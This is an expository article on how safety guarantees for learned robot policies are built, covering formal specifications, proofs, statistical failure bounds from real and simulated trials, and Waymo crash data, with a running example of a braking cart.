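# Safety guarantees for learned robot policies in environments that cannot be fully modelled

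## What a robot safety guarantee consists of

A learned robot policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that engineers train instead of programming by hand. It takes in what the robot senses and outputs what the robot should do next. A safety guarantee for such a policy is a statement, backed by a proof or by statistics, that the robot will avoid a specified harm under stated conditions. The conditions are the hard part because nobody has complete equations for a kitchen floor, a cardboard box or a person who changes direction, so every guarantee relies on some approximation of the world.

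Many current policies are vision-language-action models: networks that start from a model pretrained on web images and text and then learn to produce motor commands. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as

π(Aₜ | oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at time t (camera images, an instruction in words, and sensor readings of the robot's own body) and Aₜ is a short sequence of future actions. The formula is a probability distribution over actions, so the same scene can lead to different movements. Most recent models have three to seven billion parameters, but *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a backbone with 552 billion parameters.

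The environment is everything that determines what happens after an action: the robot's body, objects, people, surfaces and sensors. The policy and the environment form a closed loop, in which each one's output is the other's input. A rollout is one run of that loop from a starting situation to an end time. Safety is a property of the closed loop, because the same command from the same network can be safe on one floor and dangerous on another.

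### A cart, a person and a specification

A cart is driving at 2 m/s towards a person standing still, and its learned policy starts braking when they are 1.2 m apart. A vehicle at speed v that slows at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. On a dry floor the brakes slow this cart at 2 m/s², so it stops in 1.0 m, with 0.2 m to spare. On a wet floor they slow it at only 1 m/s², so it would need 2.0 m to stop and hits the person at √(4 − 2.4), or about 1.26 m/s. The policy does the same thing in both cases, but the cart hits the person on any floor where it slows at less than about 1.67 m/s².

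Before anyone can prove or measure safety here, someone has to write down which rollouts count as safe. That precise statement is the specification. Engineers often write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for properties that unfold over time. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe a popular version for continuous measurements, signal temporal logic. With d for the distance in metres between cart and person, a specification for the cart is

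□[0,10] (d > 0)

This formula means that the distance is greater than zero at every moment of the next ten seconds. The square means "always" and the brackets give the time window. A diamond, ◇, means "eventually". If g is the distance to the loading bay, ◇[0,60] (g < 0.1) requires the cart to come within ten centimetres of the bay at some point in the next minute. The logic also measures the degree of success, which researchers call robustness. For the dry-floor rollout, it is 0.2 m, the smallest value d takes.

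*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) distinguishes safety properties, which require that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually does. A single recorded collision disproves a safety property that rules out collisions. A cart with a flat battery satisfies that property, so a safety guarantee alone doesn't show that the robot does any work.

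The cart's specification deliberately does not mention a neural network. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) recommend specifying the whole system, because it is hard to define correct behaviour for a component that recognises people in images but easy to define a minimum distance between a vehicle and everything around it.

### Three things called a black box

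Robot researchers use "black box" to describe three different kinds of ignorance, and a method that addresses one may not help with the others.

A network that nobody can interpret is one kind of black box. An engineer may have all of its billions of weights and still be unable to work out from them when the robot will brake. Corso and colleagues apply the term "black box" to any system whose model is unknown "or is too complex to explicitly reason about". They note that provers can handle small networks by analysing the weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for those techniques.

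"Black box" can also refer to dynamics that nobody has written down, such as how a tyre grips a wet floor or how a bag of rice slumps in a gripper. *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (2020) uses the term for systems that have no model but whose states an observer can record at certain moments for a given input.

Some systems can be run by outsiders but not inspected, and others are closed to outsiders entirely. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) made its robot reasoning model available on a public platform but offered the models that produce actions only to early-access partners. This restriction is commercial, and a contract could lift it.

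Engineers could understand a policy completely and still not know the environment it will run in. Anyone can download OpenVLA or NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and inspect every parameter, but even a perfect account of how the network works would not reveal the friction of the floor in a particular warehouse. Seshia and colleagues doubt that engineers could even list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic.

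The statistical literature uses "white-box" and "black-box" in a fourth sense, which causes confusion. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) calls a system white-box if the tester can generate as many runs as desired, and black-box if only a fixed batch of past runs exists. By that definition, a secret policy behind an interface is white-box if the tester can keep running it in the loop.

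### Claims about every rollout

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept both a formal proof and a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation as quantitative safety guarantees. The two have different logical shapes. A proof about a policy π, an environment model M and a specification φ has the form

for every rollout τ that π can produce in M: τ satisfies φ

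An environment model represents the environment in the safety argument. It can be a set of equations, a simulator or a set of assumptions. Seshia and colleagues describe the standard verification procedure as a program with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The program reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the program typically also returns a counterexample, which is a concrete run that violates the property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that the environment is specified separately to make the assumptions explicit.

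For the cart on a dry floor, the proof takes one line. If M fixes the speed at 2 m/s and the braking at 2 m/s², and the person stands still, then the stopping distance is 1.0 m, which is less than 1.2 m, so d stays above zero. When somebody mops the floor, the cart hits the person. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply to the wet floor because M does not include it.

That line also depends on the brakes acting the instant the policy calls for them. At 2 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second uses up the whole 0.2 m margin. Yu and colleagues report a median of 216 milliseconds between sending an observation to their large policy and receiving actions back, during which this cart would travel 43 centimetres. A usable M therefore has to include the computer's delay as well as the floor.

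The obvious repair is to let M contain more, for example any braking rate between 1 and 2 m/s². The proof then fails for this policy because the wet-floor collision is a counterexample, and the engineer has to retrain the cart to start braking more than 2.0 m away. If M also allows ice at 0.2 m/s², the cart must start braking more than 10 m from anyone, which in a busy warehouse may mean that it hardly moves. Seshia and colleagues make a related point about traffic, that a model broad enough to cover everything will probably produce so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless in practice. For realistic robots, the deduction also takes far more than one line, and researchers compute reachable sets or search for barrier certificates to carry it out.

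### Claims about a failure rate

A statistical bound can do without equations. A tester fixes the policy, draws n situations at random from a distribution D, runs the robot in each, counts the failures and computes an upper limit ε from the count, for instance with the binomial distribution. The resulting claim has one probability inside another:

Pr over test batches [ Pr over a new rollout from D (the rollout violates φ) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

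*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) describes "two layers of probability". The policy, D and φ are fixed before testing, and together they determine the true failure probability, which is unknown. The tester then draws a test batch at random, and a different batch would have given a different ε. The new rollout happens last. The chance that the tester drew a misleading batch is δ, while ε is an upper limit on how often the robot fails.

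Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, computed a bound on a simulated walking robot's failure probability 1,000 times, each time from a fresh batch of 100 rollouts, with δ set at 0.2. Some of the bounds fell below the robot's true failure rate, as estimated from 10,000 rollouts. The outer layer of the guarantee allows for this, because a method with δ = 0.2 may produce a bound that is too low up to one time in five.

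Suppose a supplier certifies the cart with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, and a fleet makes 10,000 approaches to people every day. If the bound is correct, the fleet should average at most 100 collisions a day. The 5% is the risk that the testing procedure yields a bound that is too low, not an additional collision rate. If the bound is too low, the true rate exceeds 1% by an unknown amount for every cart in the fleet at once. Calling the cart "95% safe" therefore misreads the formula, as does calling it "99% safe" without mentioning δ.

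Notation doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because it varies between papers. Dietrich and colleagues write β for what Vincent and colleagues call δ. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses δ for the minimum probability that a "(δ, ρ)-safe" certificate holds, so a good δ there is close to one.

The claim is also an average over D, which distinguishes it from a proof more than the role of chance does. Suppose one floor in 200 is wet, and the cart hits the person on every wet floor but never on a dry one. It then fails in 0.5% of rollouts, which satisfies a bound of ε = 1%, because the bound does not apply to each floor separately.

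Dietrich and colleagues studied an example similar to the cart, in which one car brakes behind another. They took a set of starting states from which the rear car can supposedly brake without hitting the car in front, computed by assuming hard braking at 8 m/s², and tested it with braking at 3 m/s². When starting states were drawn uniformly from the set, the probability of a collision was about 0.00845. The failures were in a small region near the edge of the set, where the cars had the least room. Drivers who habitually follow too closely would start in that region far more often than a uniform draw does, so 0.00845 would be much too low for them.

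Changes in the distribution D can greatly affect how well a learned policy performs. Yu and colleagues tested their policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, and it succeeded 96.1% of the time on average. When they changed objects and scenes without retraining, average success dropped to 45.1%. In the group of tasks about handling different objects, success fell from 98.6% to 31.2% when only the surroundings changed. These rates measure task success, not safety, but a safety rate likewise describes a robot only under a particular distribution.

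Sometimes no choice of the distribution D is defensible. For example, there may be no sound basis for estimating the probability that a visitor steps sideways into the cart's path. A proof can avoid the estimate by treating the visitor's movement as a set of possibilities and requiring safety for each of them. Legay and Delahaye warn that sampling cannot check a model that mixes such unweighted choices with random ones. To use sampling, someone must first assign probabilities to the visitor's movements.

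### The five parts of a claim

A reader can judge what a guarantee is worth by looking for five things in it. For the cart, they might be as follows.

| Part | Proof | Statistical bound |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | One named set of weights that starts braking at 1.2 m | The same weights, frozen before the first trial |
| Environment model or sampling distribution | 2 m/s, braking at 2 m/s², no delay, person standing still | Approaches drawn at random from one warehouse's daily traffic |
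| Specification | d > 0 throughout | d > 0 throughout |
| Time horizon | 10 seconds | 10 seconds per approach |
| Method of checking | Algebra | Collisions counted in n independent trials, then a binomial bound |

The policy version matters because developers keep training. Between versions 1.6 and 1.7 of GR00T, according to Kadam and Parsa, NVIDIA halved the depth of the action network and lengthened the run of actions it predicts from 16 to 40 steps. A bound measured on the older version does not apply to the newer one. The statistical result in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) also requires the policy and the solver settings to be final before anyone draws the test episodes. If a team tests ten policies and reports the bound for the best one, its choice partly reflects chance, and Vincent and colleagues show that the team must apply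 a correction.

The environment entry can go out of date even if the policy stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. If human drivers then learn that such cars always yield and start cutting in front of them, the data from those miles no longer represents current driving conditions.

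The word "guarantee" does not always refer to preventing harm, so its specification needs careful reading. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) defines an "execution guarantee" for policies trained on demonstrations to mean that, from certain starting states, the policy reaches its own maximum attainable success rate. A policy whose maximum is 70% can therefore have an execution guarantee and still fail in three runs out of ten. This may be useful to know, but it does not ensure that nobody gets hurt.

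Safety guarantees tend to cover short time horizons. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) requires zero constraint violations over a finite horizon, which it describes as standard practice in verifying aircraft and cars. Over a long horizon, small errors in the environment model accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that if the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a proof over n steps supports real-world confidence of only (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001 and the robot takes ten steps a second, a flawless proof about one minute of operation supports about 55% confidence.

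The method of checking determines which kind of claim the evidence can support. Many teams use falsification, which means searching in simulation for conditions that make the policy fail. This is a good way to find bugs, but a search that finds no failures does not prove that every rollout is safe. Nor does it show, without further statistical work, that failures are rarer than some ε. Both kinds of claim can also be made about one controller, but for different properties. The model-predictive-control paper proves that its controller respects its constraints under the nominal model, whatever the neural network proposes. Its statistical bounds cover how often the controller uses the network's proposals, and how much performance it loses against a conventional controller that solves the full optimisation problem. They do not bound the collision rate.

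## Failure bounds from repeated real-world trials

The most direct way to get a statistical bound is to run the physical robot many times and count its failures. The trials have to be a fair sample of the work the robot will do.

### From a clean test to an upper limit

Suppose the cart hits the person with probability p on each approach, and no approach affects another. The chance of n clean approaches is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad cart can get through a short test by luck, so a clean test never shows that p is zero. It does rule out any p so high that a clean test would have been a fluke. At 95% confidence, a fluke means a result with a chance below 5%, so the upper limit solves

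(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

When some trials fail, testers commonly use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. With k failures in n trials, the upper limit is the p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is exactly 5%:

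Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0, only the first term remains, so the formula reduces to the one for a clean test. For larger k, a computer finds p by trial and error.

| Trials | 95% limit, no failures | 95% limit, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.6% |
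| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Twenty demonstrations without a failure are therefore consistent with a robot that fails one time in eight. A single failure at any of these test lengths raises the upper bound on the failure rate by more than half.

### Fifty attempts at pouring ice

Robot laboratories rarely run 300 trials. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) note that researchers often run fewer than 50 rollouts and report the plain success rate. They studied behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to imitate human demonstrations, often given by steering the robot remotely. Such a policy needs no simulator for training, so its developers may not have an accurate one for testing.

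Vincent and colleagues use the results of n trials to compute a lower limit on the probability of success, which is equivalent to an upper limit on the probability of failure. Their limit is tighter than Clopper–Pearson's. Because successes come in whole numbers, Clopper–Pearson usually cannot achieve exactly 95% confidence and gives a more cautious limit instead. Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which fills the gaps between whole numbers and makes the confidence exact, but also means that two testers with identical results can report different limits.

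That is tolerable for comparing success rates but awkward for safety. By their formula, if every trial succeeds and the random number exceeds 0.95, the lower limit on success is exactly 100%. One clean test in twenty would therefore certify that the robot never fails, even if the test consisted of five trials. The method still errs no more than 5% of the time over many tests, but nobody should rely on such a certificate to put a cart among people. The Clopper–Pearson method avoids this problem because its lower limit is always below 100%.

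The team tested the method on five policies for simulated manipulation tasks, changing the colours of objects or surroundings. For each task they computed 100 limits from 40 rollouts apiece and compared them with the success rate over 1,000 rollouts. The limits held in 90% to 97% of cases, against a nominal 95%. The plain averages overestimated the success rate about half the time, as expected of an unbiased estimate. A lime-green can on a beige floor badly hurt one policy's performance, while a blue cube made little difference to another, and the team saw no obvious reason for the difference.

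The hardware trials tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. The robot succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts with another red object in view, and in 38 of 50 with only objects of other colours. The 95% lower confidence bounds on the success rate were 0.035 and 0.641, respectively. A user who needs 60% success could therefore accept the robot in the second setting but not in the first. Even the better result only shows, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails at most 35.9% of the time.

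The same approach can compare two policies. Vincent and colleagues used published results for RT-2, a vision-language-action model, and its rival VC-1 to compute a lower limit on RT-2's performance and an upper limit on VC-1's, each at 97.5% confidence. RT-2's lower limit was above VC-1's upper limit in each of three settings, so the team concluded with 95% confidence per setting that RT-2 was better.

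A tester can also record a number instead of a pass or fail, such as the smallest gap between cart and person. The paper bounds the whole distribution of that number by shifting the observed distribution towards worse values by a fixed amount, which is about 7 percentage points for 300 trials. This bound is informative about typical gaps but weak on rare events. After 300 stops without a collision, it gives an upper limit of about 7% on the collision rate, while the simple count gives 1%.

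### Choosing the number of trials in advance

A tester who wants to claim a failure rate of at most p can solve the zero-failure formula for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Bounding the failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence requires 299 trials without a failure, and bounding it at 0.1% requires 2,995. At 99% confidence, the 1% bound requires 459. If one stop and the reset after it take five minutes, 299 trials take about 25 hours and 2,995 take about 250. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that real attempts also require equipment, energy and human supervision, and that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue.

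Vincent and colleagues also let the tester choose how tight the limit should be. They measure tightness by how far the limit falls below the true success rate on average, in the worst case. Their software then finds the smallest number of rollouts that achieves the chosen tightness. For the 50 ice-pouring rollouts, the worst-case average gap was 0.118.

A test plan that allows no failures can reject a robot that meets the requirement. A cart that fails once in 200 approaches has half the failure rate that a 1% requirement allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To give that cart about an 80% chance of passing, the tester would need roughly 1,940 trials, with up to 12 failures allowed. The closer a robot's failure rate is to the limit, the more trials it takes to show that the rate is below it.

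The tester must fix the test plan before the first trial. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting conditions. They warn against continuing trials until enough results look favourable.

Suppose a tester plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 473, where the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate with one failure is 1%. Either trial count is valid if chosen beforehand. But a cart with a failure rate just above 1% now has two ways to pass: 299 clean trials, or one failure in the first 299 followed by 174 clean trials. Its total chance of being wrongly certified is 7.6% instead of 5%. Restarting the count after every failure is much worse, because any cart that sometimes stops will eventually produce 299 clean stops in a row. A cart that fails 2% of the time would need about 21,000 approaches on average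 to do so.

Testers who want to look at results as they arrive can use confidence sequences, as Vincent and colleagues suggest. A confidence sequence gives a limit after every trial and keeps the chance that any of these limits is ever wrong below 5%. Testers can therefore stop at any time, but the limits are looser than ordinary ones for the same number of trials.

### What the bound needs from the environment

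These bounds require no knowledge of the physics, the network or the training data, and they do not depend on the number of cameras or joints. Vincent and colleagues do require the results to be independent and identically distributed, meaning that no rollout influences another and that conditions do not shift between rollouts, as they would if the sun set halfway through a test. To support a claim about deployment, the trials must also be sampled from the conditions in which people will use the robot.

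Ordinary test practice can easily break these conditions. A warehouse team might do 30 stops on each of ten floors and report 300 trials. If the floor alone decides whether the cart stops in time, repeating the test on the same floor adds no information. The team effectively has ten trials, and its limit on the failure rate is 26% rather than 1%. The same arithmetic applies if one operator sets up every run and always puts the person directly in front of the cart, where the sensors see best. One trial can also affect the next by denting the bumper or overheating the brakes.

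A software update resets the trial count unless someone can argue that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one. A new site changes the distribution of floors, lighting and people. Vincent and colleagues say their bounds are valid for the environment where they collected their samples, and they ran new trials in unfamiliar conditions.

For the cart, 300 clean stops on dry floors give a limit of about 1% for dry floors. This is no evidence at all about wet ones, on which this cart always hits the person. If w is the share of approaches on wet floors, and the tester assumes the worst about them, the limit for all approaches is

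w + (1 − w) × 1%

If one approach in ten is on a wet floor, that comes to about 10.9%. The test data cannot lower the first term, because the tester did not test on wet floors.

Sampling approaches at random from the warehouse's real traffic would make the claim about the average valid. But if only one approach in 200 is on a wet floor, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no wet floors. Wet floors therefore need separate tests, and a 1% limit for them alone requires another 299 stops without a failure, which this cart could not achieve because it would fail on the first.

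### Failures that hardly ever happen

For a robot that runs continuously, failures per hour is a more natural measure. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate r, the chance of no failures in T hours is e^(−rT), and the 95% upper limit on r after T failure-free hours is about 3/T. Showing that the rate is below one failure in a million hours therefore takes about three million failure-free hours. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or nearly three and a half years for 100 robots. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. Every robot must also run the same policy and do the same kind of work throughout.

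*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their cars' death rate was no higher, developers would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

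That case requires the fewest miles, because it assumes a perfect record. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% means waiting for about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 11 billion miles. More frequent harms need far less driving: 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would match the human injury rate. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars, and would need other evidence such as simulation.

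Some safety engineers object to assuming that nothing is known about a car's safety before it is driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some initial confidence, and that the useful question is how much driving adds to it. The answer depends heavily on that initial confidence. Suppose a car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. After 50 million miles without a death, someone who was initially 50% confident that the car was good should be about 90% confident, while someone who started at 10% should be only 51% confident. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

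### The robotaxi record

Google's project became Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Such a distance looked out of reach in 2016. It is nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths. Waymo does not report a separate death rate because it considers its mileage still too small for a statistically significant result.

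Waymo publishes data on crashes that cause a serious injury or a death. It had 95% fewer of these than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. For three events, the counterpart of the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the crash rate is about 0.029 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo's rate is 0.67 per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77.

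Waymo chose these methods and published the results itself, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried one out in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Companies had to report even trivial bumps by driverless cars until a rule change in June 2025, whereas people fail to report many real crashes. The three researchers therefore read the account of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

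The comparison rests on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the result varied by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes in the period. For 50 million miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 6 per 100 million miles. That limit is more than five times the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, so the fleet record is still weak evidence on deaths, although it is strong evidence on injuries.

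The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out in its report on the study that cars without passengers could make the injury figures look better, since fewer people can get hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It adds that airbags deploy whether or not its car is empty, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This reply answers most of the objection, but not the part about injuries inside the Waymo car.

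Laboratory trials could not produce this kind of evidence. On public roads, passengers decide where the cars go, and other road users are not test participants and behave as they please. The cars also drive far enough for crashes to be analysed by type. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions. Teoh and colleagues help to explain the gap. They found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers hit them from behind only 40% less often. A test track with a few professional drivers would be unlikely to reveal this difference.

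All of these comparisons leave out freeways, just as the cart's record leaves out wet floors. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because the software could fail to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that every recalled car had the fault. In November, California ordered the company off its freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The state's motor vehicle department said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. It then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two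 Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Hundreds of millions of miles on surface streets could not have bounded how often the cars would drive into closed construction zones on freeways.

A large fleet samples many more situations than one car could, but its cars run the same driving software and can share a fault, as 4,488 of them did. The mileage also spans more than one version of that software. Waymo pools all releases to date, arguing that splitting the miles would leave too few for each and that recent driving makes up most of the total. The pooled rate is a fair description of the service's record so far, but it is a valid bound for the current release only if that release is no worse than the average of its predecessors. To show from a new release's driving alone that it has a lower serious-injury rate than the human benchmark, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without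 such a crash, and would have to start again after the next update.

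## Simulated trials and the gap between simulator and reality

A simulator can run trials in minutes that would take a warehouse team weeks, and simulated collisions injure nobody. The developer can repeat the trials after every software update. But the resulting safety bound applies only to the simulated cart, so a claim about the real cart also needs an argument about how much the two differ.

### Sampling until the bound is met

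Statistical model checking is the standard way to get a bound from simulated trials. Ordinary model checking checks every state a model can reach, which is impossible when there are too many. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes statistical model checking as an alternative that simulates a sample of runs and estimates how often the specification holds.

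To check the cart, an engineer fixes the policy, the specification (d > 0 for ten seconds) and a distribution of scenarios that vary in floor friction, load and where the person stands. A program draws a scenario at random, simulates the closed loop for ten seconds and records a pass or a fail. It repeats this until a stopping rule is met. The simplest rule requires a fixed number of runs without a failure, which the same binomial formula gives as for physical trials. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% with 99% confidence takes 4,603 such runs. These would take about 380 hours with a physical cart at five minutes per run, and take about four minutes with 200 simulated carts running in parallel at real-time speed.

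Other rules let the program stop as soon as the results are clear enough. *Statistical Model Checking based Analysis of Biological Networks* (2018) describes one that compares two hypotheses after every run. Suppose the engineer wants to distinguish a cart that fails at most 0.1% of the time from one that fails at least 1% of the time, with about a 1% chance of error either way. A run without a collision is 1.009 times as likely with the safer cart, and a collision is ten times as likely with the more dangerous one. The program updates the odds by the matching factor after each run and stops when they reach 99 to 1 in either direction. A cart without collisions passes after 508 runs, and each collision adds about 254. Checking after every run does no harm here because the thresholds already allow for it.

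In simulated trials, the policy can remain a black box. In a method by Gros and colleagues, described in the 2023 review, the network only supplies the next action, but the tester still needs an executable model of everything else. Vincent and colleagues compare a simulator to an elaborate random number generator. Their bounds assume that the simulator reproduces the real system's randomness exactly, which they concede is never quite true.

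### Searching for the worst case

Random sampling spends most of its runs on uneventful approaches, whereas falsification searches for failures. An optimiser takes the robustness of each run, here the smallest gap between cart and person, and chooses the next scenario to try to reduce it. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (Akella, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) fits a statistical model to the results so far and next tests the scenario with the greatest expected improvement. This method suits slow simulations with few parameters.

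If the search finds no collision in 10,000 runs, the binomial formula still gives no bound on the probability of collision, because the optimiser chose those runs and they are not a random sample. The search may have covered only one region of the scenario space and missed the region where the cart fails.

A search that finds no failures becomes evidence of safety once someone can show what range of conditions each run covers. For example, the cart that starts braking at 1.2 m slows at between 1.8 and 3 m/s², depending on the floor. Within that range, changing the braking rate by 0.1 m/s² changes the final gap by at most 6.2 cm. Six simulated runs, at 1.9, 2.1 and so on up to 2.9 m/s², therefore cover the whole range. The smallest gap among them is 14.7 cm, so the gap is at least 8 cm on every floor in that range.

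With ten uncertain quantities instead of one, the same grid would need 6¹⁰ runs, or about 60 million. The argument also depends on the 6.2 cm limit, which comes from knowing the equation. A learned policy that suddenly stops recognising people in dim light would have no such limit, because its gap would jump.

Akella and colleagues extend a worst-case result to the real machine. Let h be the smallest robustness over all environments in the simulator. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the robustness measure, meaning the most it can change per unit of difference between two trajectories. Suppose that in every environment the real trajectory stays within e of the simulated one with probability at least 1 − λ. They prove that if

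h ≥ L·e

then the real system meets its specification with probability at least 1 − λ. For the cart, h is at least 8 cm and L is 1, because moving the cart by a centimetre changes the gap by at most a centimetre. If the simulator is accurate to 5 cm in 99% of runs, the real cart stops in time at least 99% of the time. That holds for each floor separately, not just on average. But someone has to establish the 5 cm, and the search has to have found the true minimum.

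### Estimating rare failures

Suppose there is oil on one floor in 10,000, and the cart hits the person in 30% of approaches on oil. The collision rate is 3 in 100,000, and ordinary sampling would need about 5.9 million runs to estimate it to within about 7.5%. Importance sampling can do this with 1,000 runs. The engineer puts oil on half of the simulated floors and gives each oily run a weight of 0.0002 to correct for the extra oil. About 150 runs end in a collision, so the weighted average over all 1,000 runs is about 3 in 100,000.

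The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the engineer has guessed where failures occur. If the policy also fails to see people in dark coats on dry floors, the 500 or so dry runs may miss it. A single collision among them would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to roughly 2 in 1,000, more than 60 times the previous figure. Without separate evidence that dry floors are safe, 500 dry runs without a collision only bound the failure rate there at about 0.6%. The weights also depend on how often oil occurs in the real warehouse, which simulation cannot determine.

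Splitting requires less guesswork. The program keeps the runs in which the robot comes within half a metre of a collision, restarts many simulations from those moments, keeps the ones that come within 20 cm, and so on until some collide. If one run in ten passes at each of four stages, the collision rate is one in 10,000, and a few thousand runs are enough for a rough estimate. The method doesn't help with failures that have no near misses, such as a sudden loss of vision, because there are no earlier moments to restart from.

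### Putting the check inside the training loop

Most verification work tests a finished policy. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (August 2026), Riccardo Curcio, Hongpeng Cao and Marco Caccamo instead alternate training and statistical checking. They build on *SMC-ES* (2026), an earlier method that Curcio developed with other colleagues, and add an operating region that grows during training.

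The researchers first use ordinary control theory to approximate the robot with linear equations, compute a linear controller, and find an ellipsoid of states from which that controller provably keeps the linear model within its limits. They then train a neural network on the same ellipsoid with an evolution strategy, which makes many copies of the network with small random changes, runs them all, and shifts the weights towards the copies that did better.

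Once a network passes its training scenarios, the program runs the statistical check on newly drawn ones, with ε and δ both set to 1%. It adds any failures to the training set and resumes training. If there are no failures, it stretches the ellipsoid along one axis and starts again. If no network passes on the larger region, the program returns to the last network that passed and stops stretching the ellipsoid along that axis.

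The final region was 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for a cartpole (a cart that balances a pole) and 224.04 times as large for a simulated quadrotor drone. The method maximises volume. If these factors are ratios of volume, both amount to stretching each axis by about 57% on average, because the cartpole's state has four dimensions and the drone's has twelve.

The claims about the two regions also differ. The linear controller's guarantee has no time limit and no exceptions, but it applies only to a linear model. The network's certificate covers a fuller simulation over a finite horizon and allows up to 1% of scenarios to fail. Four policies from conventional reinforcement learning exceeded that limit, violating constraints in 2.55% to 47.62% of scenarios on the original regions.

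Repeating the check weakens the stated confidence, as restarting a physical test does. If training submitted 20 networks with violation rates just above 1%, the chance that at least one would pass could reach 18%. The paper restarts each check from scratch but describes no correction for the number of attempts. A simple correction would allow a 0.5% chance of error on the first attempt and halve it on each later one. The tenth attempt would need about 1,150 clean runs instead of 459, which is easy to do in simulation.

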